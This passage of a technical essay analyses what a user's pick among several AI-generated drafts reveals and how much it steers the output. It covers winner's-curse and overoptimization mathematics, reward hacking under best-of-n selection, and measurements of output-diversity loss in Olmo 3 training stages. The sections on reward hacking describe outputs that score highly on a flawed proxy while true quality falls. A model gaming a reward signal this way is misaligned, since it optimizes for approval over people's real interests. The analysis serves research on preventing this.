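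*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar share for 21 language models. With the usual sampling, 15% of sets of four contained a reply expressing traditional values (which include religious ones). When the prompt asked for four replies representing diverse values, the share was 60%. If the same shares held for religious drafts, a pick would yield at most 0.15 bits with the usual sampling and 0.60 bits with the diverse prompt.

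Real picks would give less information, because people choose noisily. Suppose a set has one religious and three secular drafts, and each user scores the kind she wants two points above the other. Under the Luce rule, a religious user picks the religious draft 71% of the time, and a secular user picks it 4% of the time. The pick then gives 0.39 bits instead of one, and the averages fall to 0.06 and 0.24.

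Picks from the more informative set are also more predictable. If users pick without noise and are indifferent among drafts of the kind they want, a pick from this mixed set has 1.79 bits of entropy, compared with 2 bits for a pick from four drafts that everyone likes equally.

Showing more drafts is a slow remedy. If the drafts were independent, a 15% chance of at least one religious draft in four would mean that about 4% of single drafts are religious. The user would have to read 23 drafts for a 60% chance of finding one. The models can write religious drafts, since a one-sentence change to the prompt produced the 60%. Zhang and colleagues say that the models know about the missing values but don't express them by default.

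Repeated use helps more. Over four separate requests, a user has a 48% chance of seeing at least one mixed set at 15% coverage, and a 97% chance at 60% coverage. One noiseless pick from a mixed set is enough to show which kind of user she is.

A developer who only counts picks will badly underestimate demand for religious drafts. Half of users want one but can choose it only when it appears, so religious drafts get 7.5% of picks at 15% coverage and 30% at 60% coverage. The developer can correct this by recording the rejected drafts along with the chosen one and counting only picks from mixed sets.

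### How far each selection steers the output

A pick gives information about the user and also steers the outputs by changing their distribution. When the user picks among four drafts, that change is at most $\ln 4 - 3/4$, or 0.64 nats, of KL divergence.

Published distances for tuned models are mostly larger. In the project on Reddit summaries, six models tuned by reinforcement learning ended between 1.8 and 19 nats from the supervised models they started from. The largest, with 6.7 billion parameters, ended at 14. Gao and colleagues put best-of-1,000 at about 6 nats and best-of-60,000 at about 10. On these figures, training moves the output 3 to 30 times as far as the live pick does.

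That ratio is only rough. To move the distribution by 14 nats, best-of-$n$ would need about three million drafts per request, and it is implausible that the tuned summarizer's output matches the best of three million summaries. Gao and colleagues explain why KL grows so differently under the two methods. Best-of-$n$ searches close to the starting model, and its KL grows with $\log n$. Reinforcement learning changes the model step by step, each step starting from the last, so without a penalty its KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. They found that the two methods look much more alike when compared by the gain in the reward model's score.

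KL also adds up over the length of a text. A shift of 0.1 nats per token gives 14 nats over 140 tokens, though a reader might hardly notice the shift in any one sentence.

The distances of two rounds also don't add up. Two rounds of best-of-4 move the output 1.84 nats in total if no output repeats, although each round alone moves it only 0.64 nats.

The distance is also a poor guide to whether the steering did any good. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tuned models of three sizes with DPO and two related methods, at seven strengths each, and had GPT-4 judge the models' summaries. As KL increased, quality rose and then fell. Under the same settings, the smallest model moved much further than the larger ones and wrote worse summaries.

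If the generator repeats itself, the live pick shifts the output distribution by well under 0.64 nats. Beirami and colleagues work through an extreme case, a generator with only two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Picking the best of four there shifts the distribution by 0.46 nats, and no number of draws can shift it by more than 0.69. If training has already raised the better output's probability to 90%, picking the best of four shifts the distribution by only 0.10 nats.

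### Is the live pick redundant?

One view is that a user's pick among four good drafts is mostly noise, because the generator has already learned what people approve of and she will tend to approve of the same things. The opposing view is that choosing lets her use her private knowledge, her own taste and her right to turn down all four drafts, none of which average approval can supply.

Both sides can agree on an identity that splits the steering done by live picks into two parts. Let $\pi$ be the tuned generator, $p_u$ the distribution of drafts that a user of kind $u$ ends up with, and $\bar{p}$ the average of these over all users. Then

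$$\mathbb{E}_u\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_u \,\|\, \pi) = D_{\text{KL}}(\bar{p} \,\|\, \pi) + \mathbb{E}_u\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_u \,\|\, \bar{p})$$

The first term on the right is the average shift that users make by picking. A developer could train this shift into the generator in advance, so in the long run users would not need to pick among drafts to get it. The second term is the mutual information between the kind of user and the draft she ends up with. A generator that cannot tell users apart cannot supply this part.

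Suppose a generator writes religious and secular drafts equally often. If every user wants a secular draft, picking among four steers the output by 0.46 nats, all of it in the first term. One round of retraining on the picks would build that preference into the generator. If half the users want each kind, each user's picks still steer the output by 0.46 nats, but the picks pooled across users are split evenly, as the generator's drafts were. The first term is then zero, and the whole 0.46 nats is personal. Retraining on those picks would change nothing, so the next user would need to do just as much picking.

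The live pick adds information only if users disagree, the drafts differ on the point of disagreement, and the user can see the difference by reading them. Labelers who did not contribute to InstructGPT's training data also preferred it, which is evidence that users agree. But they were comparing it with a much weaker model, so their preference doesn't show how people would rank four good answers.

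When tastes differ, training on average approval can remove the options that would make a pick matter. Suppose 30% of labelers want religious messages and 70% want secular ones, and each labeler scores the kind they want two points higher. A religious draft then wins 35% of comparisons against a secular one. Suppose also that a generator starts out writing both kinds equally often and is tuned with DPO on unlimited comparisons. At $\beta = 1$, a light setting, 35% of its drafts are religious and 82% of option sets contain at least one. At $\beta = 0.1$, about one draft in 540 is religious, and fewer than 1% of option sets contain one. The 30% still want religious messages, but their picks now reveal almost nothing about that preference.

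*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that training can also favor answers that few people strongly prefer. In its example, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries have the higher average reward, but DPO favors medium ones because it ranks each answer by how often it beats a randomly drawn alternative. Medium summaries win only slightly more often (50.2% against 49.9%), but strong tuning would magnify the difference. A user who loves long summaries might then see four medium ones, and her pick among them would not show that she is dissatisfied.

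Shirali and colleagues prove that the average reward across kinds of user can't be recovered from anonymous picks, however many are collected. Suppose two thirds of users pick a certain draft over its rival 75% of the time, and the remaining third strongly dislike it and pick it 1% of the time. The draft wins about half of all comparisons, as it would if everyone were indifferent, yet its average reward is 0.8 points below its rival's. Linking picks to the same person helps, and Shirali and colleagues found that even two picks per labeler allow an improved version of DPO.

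Those who consider picks redundant can reasonably reply that users can put their private knowledge in the request. If a user knows that her colleague's father was an atheist, she can say so, and then all four drafts should be secular. Her pick would add no information on that point because she has already given it with less effort. But she can include only what she thinks to mention, and she may realize that her colleague would hate a certain phrase only when she sees it in a draft.

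Given the coverage figures, the redundancy view seems to me right about most picks, but for the wrong reason. Picks under ordinary sampling give little evidence of users' values, and this would be true even if users disagreed sharply, because the drafts that would show the disagreement are usually missing.

### Refusing, regenerating and editing

A pick among four drafts can't show whether any of them is good. Under the Luce rule, lowering every draft's score by two points leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so statisticians have to fix the overall level by convention. For instance, *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes the scores sum to zero.

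A button for refusing all four drafts gives the scale a fixed point, the value to her of writing the message herself. If refusing scores 0 and the drafts keep their original scores of 1.0, 0.5, 0 and 0, then under the Luce rule she refuses 14% of the time. If every draft scores two points lower, she refuses 54% of the time. Each draft's share of the remaining picks is the same in both cases, so a developer who logs only picks couldn't tell them apart.

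Refusals are also informative when the option a user wants is missing. In the earlier example, there are two equally common kinds of user and coverage is 15%. If religious users reject an all-secular set half the time and secular users never do, each all-secular set yields 0.31 bits on average instead of none, and the overall yield rises from 0.15 bits to 0.41. If secular users also reject 10% of these sets for other reasons, the overall yield is 0.27 bits.

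A user who asks for four new drafts rejects the current ones and gets another chance at a suitable one. That chance is poor if the generator keeps producing the same kinds of drafts. At 15% coverage, a religious user would need between six and seven sets on average to see one religious draft, compared with fewer than two at 60%. Many users would give up before then and settle for a draft they didn't want, and a developer might mistake that pick for satisfaction.

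In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), Bıyık and colleagues let users answer "about equal" so that those who couldn't tell two options apart didn't have to pick one at random. Adding this answer stopped volume removal, a method for choosing which questions to ask, from treating identical options as the ideal question. Choosing questions by how much information they would provide still taught the robot faster.

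Each further question also takes the user some effort. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a system choosing questions by information should stop asking as soon as the effort of answering the best remaining question outweighs the value of its information. Asking a user to choose among four near-copies of a draft fails that test if answering takes any effort at all. But *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) points out that reducing uncertainty about a person is not always the system's purpose. The woman with the bereaved colleague wants a message she can send. If the developer already knew that she wanted a religious one, her choice of it over three secular drafts would provide no information but would still be very valuable to her.

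Editing gives the most information because the option set doesn't limit it, whereas a pick among four can carry at most two bits. If she adds a line about prayer to a secular draft, an observer learns at once what might have taken many sets to discover. Written reasons can do the same, and Zhang and colleagues collected them for 44% of the choices in their dataset. But an edit is harder to interpret than a pick. The line about prayer may reflect her own faith or only her colleague's, and if a developer trains a model on it as her taste, the model could get her next message wrong.

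## Theory: errors that the training signal and the live choice share

A person choosing among drafts can also repeat the labelers' mistakes. Suppose the contractors who ranked messages and the woman writing to her colleague all like a confident tone and extra length, though neither comforts him. How much her choice then hurts him depends on how much of the approval the drafts received was deserved.

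### Approval as quality plus error

Write the approval of a draft as

$$A = Q + E$$

where $Q$ is its true quality and $E$ is the approval it gets for other reasons, such as tone or length. Let both be normal across the untuned model's drafts, independent of each other, with mean 0 and variance 1. Approval then has variance 2. Quality and error enter the sum in the same way, so a draft with approval $a$ has an expected quality of $a/2$ and an expected error of $a/2$. Anyone who selects on approval alone raises the two equally.

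After best-of-4 training, the average draft has an approval of $1.029 \times \sqrt{2} = 1.46$, made up of 0.73 of quality and 0.73 of error. If the user then picks the best of four on the same criterion, the result is the best of 16 untuned drafts. Its approval averages $1.766 \times \sqrt{2} = 2.50$, split equally between quality and error. Her pick adds 0.52 to each, and the approval of the draft she sends exceeds its quality by 1.25 on average.

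Economists call this the winner's curse. The highest bidder in an auction has usually overestimated what the item is worth, because overestimating helps a bidder win. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to best-of-$n$, where the winning output tends to be one that the reward model has overrated. An observer who knew the two variances could correct for the curse by halving the approval score, but the user doesn't know them and can't learn them from the drafts.

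Quality never falls in this model. Each further round of selection adds some, in shrinking amounts, along with an equal amount of unearned approval.

### Why approval becomes a worse guide after training

Training on approval changes how approval is distributed, but it leaves the relation between approval and quality alone. Among drafts with approval $a$, quality still varies around $a/2$ with a variance of one half. Let $v$ be the variance of the highest of $m$ standard normal draws, which is 1 for $m = 1$, 0.49 for $m = 4$ and 0.20 for $m = 64$. After best-of-$m$ training, approval has variance $2v$, quality has variance $(1+v)/2$, and their covariance is $v$. The correlation between approval and quality among the drafts on offer is therefore

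$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{v}{1+v}}$$

The correlation between the user's judgment and the true quality of the outputs falls from 0.71 with no training to 0.57 after best-of-4 training and 0.41 after best-of-64. The user judges as well as before, but training has removed most of the differences the user can detect. Statisticians call this restriction of range, and it is why an entrance exam can predict grades well among all applicants but poorly among the students a college admits.

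The same effect appears when drafts are compared in pairs. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) measures a reward model's error by how often it disagrees with true quality about which of two typical outputs is better. In the model used here, approval and quality disagree on 25% of pairs of untuned drafts, roughly 31% after best-of-4 training and roughly 37% after best-of-64. A developer who tested a reward model on untuned outputs would overestimate how well it ranks tuned ones.

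Training also makes quality and error negatively correlated. They were independent in the untuned model, but after training their correlation is $(v-1)/(v+1)$, which is −0.34 for best-of-4 and −0.66 for best-of-64. Nearly every draft from a heavily trained model has high approval, so if a draft has little polish, its approval must come from quality.

### A judge with different errors

Now suppose the user's approval is $Q + F$, where $F$ also has variance 1 but is unrelated to the error in the training signal. She is as accurate as the labelers were but tends to misjudge different drafts. The table compares her with a user who shares the labelers' errors exactly, when each picks one of four drafts.

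| Training | Correlation of training approval with quality | Quality gained, same errors | Quality gained, independent errors | Overestimate of the pick, same errors | Overestimate of the pick, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 1.25 | 0.78 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 1.66 | 0.80 |
| Best-of-64 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 2.00 | 0.81 |

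The columns for shared errors are exact for this model, apart from rounding. The columns for independent errors are approximate because they treat quality after training as normally distributed, although selection skews it slightly. The same approximation applied to shared errors gives gains of 0.51 and 0.33, where the exact values are 0.52 and 0.34, so the columns for independent errors are probably also off by about 0.01.

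After light training, it matters little whether a user's errors are independent of the labelers' errors. With best-of-4 training, a user with independent errors gains only 0.06 more than one who shares the labelers' errors. With best-of-64 training, she gains over 40% more. The two users differ much more in how far they overestimate their drafts. The user who shares the labelers' errors overestimates hers by 2.00, compared with 0.81 for the user with independent errors.

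Real users probably fall in between. The error in a training signal has at least two sources. Labelers may have liked things that don't help the reader, and the reward model may have learned their preferences imperfectly. A user can share the labelers' tastes, but she has no reason to share the reward model's learning errors. If each source accounts for half the variance of the signal's error, and half the variance of her own error comes from the tastes she shares, the two errors have a correlation of 0.5. Her pick then gains about 0.53 after best-of-4 training and 0.39 after best-of-64.

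Errors in the training signal and in the user's choice may be highly correlated, because length and tone are easy to notice in a quick read and most users judge a draft about as quickly as a contractor did. The user's knowledge of her colleague tends to lower the correlation, as does the growing use of models as judges in training, if their errors differ from people's. Developers who combine several machine scorers face the same issue. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), a workshop paper on such combinations, reports that the correlation between the scorers' errors plays a key role.

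### When a pick lowers quality

With normal errors and an unchanged criterion, a second selection always helps a little. Quality falls only if one of these assumptions fails.

The shape of the error's upper tail matters most. Keep quality normal with variance 1, let the error have any distribution, and write $f$ for the density of approval. A standard result, Tweedie's formula, gives the expected quality of a draft with approval $a$:

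$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid A = a] = -\frac{f'(a)}{f(a)}$$

For normal error with variance 1, expected quality at approval $a$ is $a/2$, which rises without limit. If the error has an exponential tail (a Laplace distribution with variance 1), expected quality levels off at 1.41. If the tail is heavier, for example so that the density of approval eventually falls like $a^{-4}$, expected quality is about $4/a$ at high $a$ and falls back toward the untuned average. Very high approval then almost always comes from a very large error, because large errors are far more common than excellent drafts.

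A condolence message could have such an error. Suppose one untuned draft in 100 contains a graceful phrase that does nothing for the bereaved, but readers prefer any draft with it to any draft without it. All else is as before. Best-of-4 training gives an average quality of 0.70, and a live pick among four raises it to 1.07. After best-of-16 training, the same pick lowers quality from 1.07 to 0.93, and after best-of-64 training, from 0.93 to 0.58. After that last pick, the winner contains the phrase 92% of the time, and the choice is mostly among the two or three drafts that have it. If the phrase sounded insincere and made a message worse by 1, average quality would end at −0.34, below that of an untuned draft.

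Khalaf and colleagues cite Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) on the same problem in training, where a KL penalty doesn't prevent overoptimization if the reward's error is heavy-tailed. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) argue that the best way to select among candidates depends on the tail of the reward distribution.

Errors may also grow as outputs become unusual. A reward model learns from ordinary outputs, and Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, explain overoptimization by the atypical outputs that a larger $n$ brings in, some of which score well through spurious correlations. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-$n$ gets worse beyond a critical $n$ under this kind of error. They also proved a limit for every selection method. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's typical (root mean squared) error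 on the generator's own outputs, and let $C$ be the average of $\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over the outputs of a better model $\pi^*$ that the method tries to match. There is always some case in which the method falls short of $\pi^*$ by at least

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$$

For a target as selective as best-of-$k$, $C$ is $k^2/(2k-1)$, or about $k/2$. The limit is then $1.4\varepsilon$ for $k = 64$ and $2.8\varepsilon$ for $k = 256$, so adding a pick among four outputs to best-of-64 training doubles the worst-case shortfall. Both figures assume that the reward model's error stays at $\varepsilon$ after the tuning, but it may grow if the developer trained the reward model on outputs from before the tuning.

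A pick also becomes nearly useless, though not harmful, when the drafts hardly differ in quality but still differ in appeal. Training on approval can't produce this in the normal model, because it narrows the spread of quality and error equally. It could happen if quality has a ceiling. Once all four drafts offer sincere sympathy and avoid saying anything hurtful, there may be little left to improve, but their charm can still vary a lot. If quality has variance 0.1 among the drafts and error has variance 1, a pick among four raises approval by 1.08, of which only 9% is quality and the rest is appeal.

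In this situation, a slight conflict between appeal and quality is enough for the pick to lower quality. This happens when the covariance of quality and error is below minus the variance of quality. If quality and error have equal variances, that would take a correlation below −1, which is impossible. If quality has a variance of 0.1 and error has a variance of 1, a correlation of −0.32 is enough.

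Heavy training can also make a pick harmful if the user is more easily swayed than the labelers were. Suppose she gives the error $k$ times the weight that the training signal gave it, so that her approval is $Q + kE$. Among untuned drafts, her pick raises quality whatever $k$ is. After training, drafts with more error tend to have lower quality, so her pick lowers quality once $k$ exceeds $(1+v)/(1-v)$. This threshold is 2.9 after best-of-4 training but only 1.5 after best-of-64. With $k = 2$, picking among four untuned drafts raises quality by 0.46, but picking among four drafts after best-of-64 training lowers it by 0.17 compared with taking one at random.

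### One turning point or several

Quality might rise and fall repeatedly as selection becomes stronger, which would make it hard to know when to stop. Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that rules this out. They describe each output by its approval rank $u$, the share of the generator's outputs that score lower, and let $r(u)$ be the true quality at that rank. The pick from best-of-$n$ has an average quality of

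$$f(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

According to the theorem, $f$ either moves in one direction as $n$ grows or has exactly one turning point. The theorem requires true quality to be bounded and non-negative. Stronger selection must also consistently favor higher ranks, meaning that for any two strengths, the ratio of the stronger method's density to the weaker one's rises with $u$. Finally, the derivative of the log density with respect to strength must be continuous and increasing in $u$. For best-of-$n$ that derivative is $1/n + \ln u$, so both conditions on the selection method hold.

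The theorem allows only four patterns. Quality can improve throughout, decline throughout, rise and then fall (reward hacking), or fall and then rise, which Khalaf and colleagues call reward grokking.

As stated, the theorem is too strong. Suppose quality is 1 for outputs with approval ranks between 50% and 80% or above 99%, and 0 for all others. The average quality of the pick is then

$$f(n) = 0.8^n - 0.5^n + 1 - 0.99^n$$

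This rises from 0.31 at $n = 1$ to 0.42 at $n = 3$, falls to 0.18 around $n = 15$, and then climbs toward 1, so it changes direction twice. The proof relies on Karlin's theorem that averaging over such a family of distributions can't create new sign changes. That theorem applies to a fixed function, but the function in the proof, $r(u)(1/n + \ln u)$, changes with $n$.

A narrower version does hold for best-of-$n$. If $r$ is smooth, integrating by parts and then differentiating with respect to $n$ gives

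$$f'(n) = \int_0^1 r'(u)\,(-\ln u)\, u^n\, du$$

Here the function that multiplies $u^n$ does not depend on $n$, and it has the same sign as $r'(u)$ because $-\ln u$ is positive. By Karlin's theorem, if quality changes direction at most once as approval rank rises, then average quality changes direction at most once as $n$ rises.

That condition is plausible when a reward model is roughly right over most of its range and goes wrong at the very top. The graceful phrase example does not meet it, because quality rises with approval until the phrase appears, drops there, and then rises again among drafts that have it. With a large enough $n$, there would be many drafts with the phrase, and the best of them would be good.

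### Hedging

Where there is a single peak, a developer can look for it. Khalaf and colleagues call this hedging, and their procedure, HedgeTune, needs a sample of outputs with both an approval score and a true score. It converts the approval scores into ranks and finds the $n$ at which the average true score stops rising, which is the solution of

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + n \ln u)\, u^{n-1}\, du = 0$$

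For example, suppose quality at approval percentile $u$ is $r(u) = u - u^{256}$, which rises until about the 98th percentile and then falls to zero at the top. The average quality of the pick from $n$ draws is $n/(n+1) - n/(n+256)$. It peaks at 0.88 with 16 draws, and is 0.78 with either 4 or 64.

The method can also soften the choice by tuning how strongly a selector that follows the Luce rule favors higher-ranked drafts. The strength is optimal when quality and approval rank have zero covariance among the picks. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues drew 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and made the true score fall as the proxy score rose within the top 5% of proxy scores. With about 50 or more draws, a tuned soft choice yielded roughly 10% more true reward than always taking the summary with the highest proxy score. By this logic, a user who picks inconsistently is unknowingly hedging,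 though nobody has tuned her inconsistency.

Another proposed method draws a random number of outputs, one plus a Poisson variable, and keeps the top one. A developer can adjust the average number of draws continuously, and the result stays within 0.007 nats of the best possible trade-off between approval and KL divergence.

HedgeTune needs the true scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a language model acting as judge, or from a stronger reward model that would take too much compute to run every time. Like the gold model of Gao and colleagues, such a judge can't be used to detect mistakes that it and the reward model used for selection both learned from people, so HedgeTune might recommend selecting more strongly for the graceful phrase.

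Yu and colleagues' remedy needs no true scores. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on the generator's ordinary outputs, and lower the score of any output where the prediction is poor, because that output is probably unusual. Huang and colleagues, and Sriraman and Block, penalize outputs that are much more likely after selection than under the generator alone. These methods guard against errors on rare outputs, but a tuned generator may produce the graceful phrase in half its drafts, and the phrase would then count as normal.

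### How many drafts to show when the generator is already tuned

If the user judges drafts as the training signal did, average quality depends only on the product of $m$ and $n$. In the example where quality peaks at a product of 16, a generator with best-of-4 training should offer four drafts, and the user's pick raises average quality from 0.78 to 0.88. A generator with best-of-16 training should offer one draft. Letting the user pick among four would lower quality to 0.78, although she would like the result better. In general, the number of drafts should be the best product divided by $m$, or one if $m$ is already larger than that product.

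The developer has to estimate $m$ for a real generator. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) converts between KL divergence and best-of-$n$ with the usual formula, by which 5 nats correspond to 405 draws. Reinforcement learning raises reward less per nat than best-of-$n$ does, so this formula would overstate $m$ for a generator tuned that way. The reward model's scores give a better estimate. Best-of-$m$ outputs have an average rank of $m/(m+1)$ when scored against the untuned model's outputs, so if a generator's outputs have an average rank of $p$, $m$ is about $p/(1-p)$. An average rank of 94% means $m$ is about 16. If the product also uses the reward model to filter drafts before showing them, that filtering counts toward $m$.

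The product rule doesn't apply when the user's errors differ from the training signal's. Under the normal model with independent errors, best-of-64 training followed by a user's pick among four gives an average quality of 2.15. Best-of-256 selection with a single signal gives 2.00, whether it happens in training or live. Selecting with two imperfect signals in succession works better than selecting harder with one, because an output that one signal overrates must also score well on the other.

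Showing more drafts still brings diminishing returns. For an untuned generator, going from four drafts to eight adds 0.28 to quality. After best-of-64 training, it adds 0.15 if the user shares the signal's errors and about 0.19 if her errors are independent, and she has twice as much to read either way. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) also found that best-of-$n$ results on coding tasks got worse for large $n$ after reinforcement learning, and it proposes training the generator directly for the best of $k$ outputs.

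The developer could avoid estimating $m$ by running the calibration on the tuned generator, with users choosing among the drafts. The developer would show users one, two or four drafts at random and compare the quality of the messages they sent. User ratings can't measure that quality, because in every case above approval rises with the number of drafts, even where quality falls. For condolence messages, the evidence would have to come from the colleagues who received them.

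## Measurements of model outputs: how alike the options are

How much a person's choice can add depends on how different the outputs are. Researchers can measure that difference without any users by sampling a model many times on one prompt and comparing the outputs. The results depend a good deal on how they define similarity.

### Four measures that can disagree

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used four measures on one family of open models. The main one is embedding distance. A neural network turns each text into a vector (an embedding) so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if the texts have nothing in common. For $K$ outputs with vectors $e_1, \dots, e_K$, the average distance is

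$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

The Vendi score turns the same cosines into an effective number of options. Put the cosines in a $K \times K$ table, divide it by $K$, and let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of the result. The score is

$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

which is 1 if all the outputs are identical and $K$ if they are all unrelated. It can separate cases that the average distance can't. Four drafts with a cosine of 0.5 between every pair have an average distance of 0.5 and a Vendi score of 2.9. If three drafts are identical and the fourth is unrelated, the average distance is again 0.5, but the score is only 1.8.

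Embeddings capture topic better than stance. "Take all the time you need" and "We look forward to seeing you on Monday" would probably have similar embeddings, since both are kind remarks to someone on leave. The contradiction measure is meant to catch such differences in stance. It uses a classifier to estimate whether one output implies or contradicts another. The score is near 0 if the outputs imply each other, near 1 if they are unrelated, and above 1 if they contradict each other on balance. The measure compares outputs sentence by sentence, in order, so two messages that make the same points in a different order can score as unrelated.

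The simplest measure counts the distinct sequences of one to five tokens in the outputs and divides by the number expected if tokens were drawn at random from the vocabulary. Sixteen paraphrases of one message score as diverse on this measure because it counts differences in wording, not meaning.

On a story-writing task, the four measures gave quite different results for the same models. Between the untuned model and a fully trained one, embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the Vendi score from 6.9 to 2.6. The contradiction score barely moved (1.16 to 1.12), and the word-sequence score rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that trained models produce much the same content in varied words. Part of the rise in the word-sequence score may occur because untuned models often get stuck repeating a few sentences, which lowers their score.

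### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

The models in that study belong to Olmo 3, a family from the Allen Institute for AI, which published a checkpoint (a copy of the model) after each stage of training. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each. One, Base, has only been through pretraining. Three come from the Think line, which reasons at length before answering, and three from the Instruct line, which answers directly. Both lines went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The other six, called RL-Zero, went from Base straight to reinforcement learning.

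Each model answered prompts from 15 tasks, including summaries, code, math, stories and questions about contested values. Most tasks had 500 prompts, and each model answered every prompt 16 times at a temperature of 0.6. (Temperature sets how random the sampling is, and lower values keep the model closer to its most likely words.) The researchers removed the Think models' reasoning and compared only the final answers.

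| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The figures are changes in embedding distance, as percentages of Base's distance, averaged over the tasks.

DPO, the stage that trains on preferences, reduced variety much less than supervised fine-tuning did, by 4 points compared with 62 in the Think line. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the Think line's supervised data, about 2.3 million worked answers from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct data came from more sources, and DPO had more variety left to remove there.

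The comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of the data, though. The Instruct line started from the Think line's supervised checkpoint, which had already lost 62 points. Its own supervised training recovered 24 points, and DPO then removed 23. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the make-up of the training data determines when and how sharply variety collapses, but they didn't train otherwise identical models on narrow and broad data. Elsewhere they say, more cautiously, that where the collapse occurs "co-varies" with the data.

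Supervised training can also pass on the effects of human approval. The sources for Instruct included GPT-4, which OpenAI had already tuned on human preferences. A model that learns to copy GPT-4's answers also copies the effects of that tuning, so some of the loss in the first column may come from OpenAI's preference tuning.

Averaged over all tasks, the effective number of options among 16 samples fell from about 3.4 for Base to about 1.8 for the final models. A set of four drafts would have fewer effective options, about 2.3 from Base and about 1.5 from a final model, if every pair of drafts were as far apart as the average pair in the study.

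Stories did worst in absolute terms, with 6.9 effective options for Base and 2.6 for both finished models. Yet GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, preferred the finished models' stories to Base's more than 97% of the time. Most of both changes had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, when the Instruct model already won 93% of comparisons and had lost about half its variety. However, Base is a weak opponent, and the comparisons didn't test whether readers offered four such stories would miss the lost variety.

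Some of the lost variety was worthless because it came from wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, distance was measured again among correct answers only. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the narrowing remained, compared with 57–64% on math, 38% on one coding benchmark and less than 10% on another. The rest of the narrowing came from dropping wrong answers.

No such correction is possible for stories or condolence messages, but a similar problem probably affects them. Base often ignores the request, and its summaries of Reddit posts beat the reference summaries only 26% of the time. Some of its 6.9 effective stories are probably text that nobody would pick, so the fall to 2.6 overstates the loss to a person choosing among drafts.

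RL-Zero models kept 93% of their variety, but partly because training changed them so little. On stories, they beat Base about half the time, as a copy of Base would. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, they got 50–61% right, against 93% for Think and 56% for Base. The benefit of variety is also clearest on GSM8K. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised Base's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but Think's by only 0.4 points, because its 16 answers were nearly all the same.

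The researchers also made the Think models answer without reasoning first, and report that this recovered no variety on any task. Their own figures for summaries contradict this. On Reddit posts, the distance between summaries doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to Base's 0.353. But the share of summaries that beat the references fell from 38% to 13%, so the added variety may only reflect different ways of writing bad summaries.

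The researchers generated all the samples at one fairly low temperature. They found that lowering it from 1.0 reduced the distance between Base's samples by only 11%, but they didn't repeat the check on the tuned models.

### Why approval tuning narrows outputs at all

DPO still accounted for more than a third of the variety that Instruct lost. One reason to expect this is that a reward model scores each output on its own. If it scores one condolence message slightly higher than another, it does so however often that message has already appeared. The objective doesn't reward the generator for offering something else.

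Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out how far this goes in the simplest case, where raters choose between two outputs and a share $p$ of them prefer $y$. The Bradley-Terry scores that reproduce this split differ by $\log(p/(1-p))$. Preference tuning divides that difference by $\beta$ and exponentiates it, so the raters' odds end up raised to the power $1/\beta$:

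$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, p^{1/\beta}$$

Developers reportedly usually set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the odds to a power between 10 and 100. At $\beta = 0.1$, an 80–20 split among raters becomes a split of 99.9999% to 0.0001% in the outputs.

The same thing happens when raters have only a slight preference. Suppose 55% of raters prefer a message that opens with "I'm so sorry" to one that opens with "I was sad to hear", and the starting model uses both equally often. At $\beta = 0.1$, the raters' odds of 1.22 become odds of 7.4 in the tuned model, so 88% of drafts open with "I'm so sorry". All four drafts in a set then open the same way 60% of the time, compared with 13% if the model had matched the raters' split.

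Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, which is a little misleading, since a heavier penalty (a larger $\beta$) keeps more variety. Their more precise complaint is that a single weight controls both parts of the penalty, a cross-entropy minus an entropy. The cross-entropy term keeps the generator to outputs that are likely under the starting model, and the entropy term keeps the outputs spread out. A developer who raises the weight to get more spread must also accept a generator that changes less.

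Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy its own weight $\alpha$, and the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, p^{1/\alpha}$$

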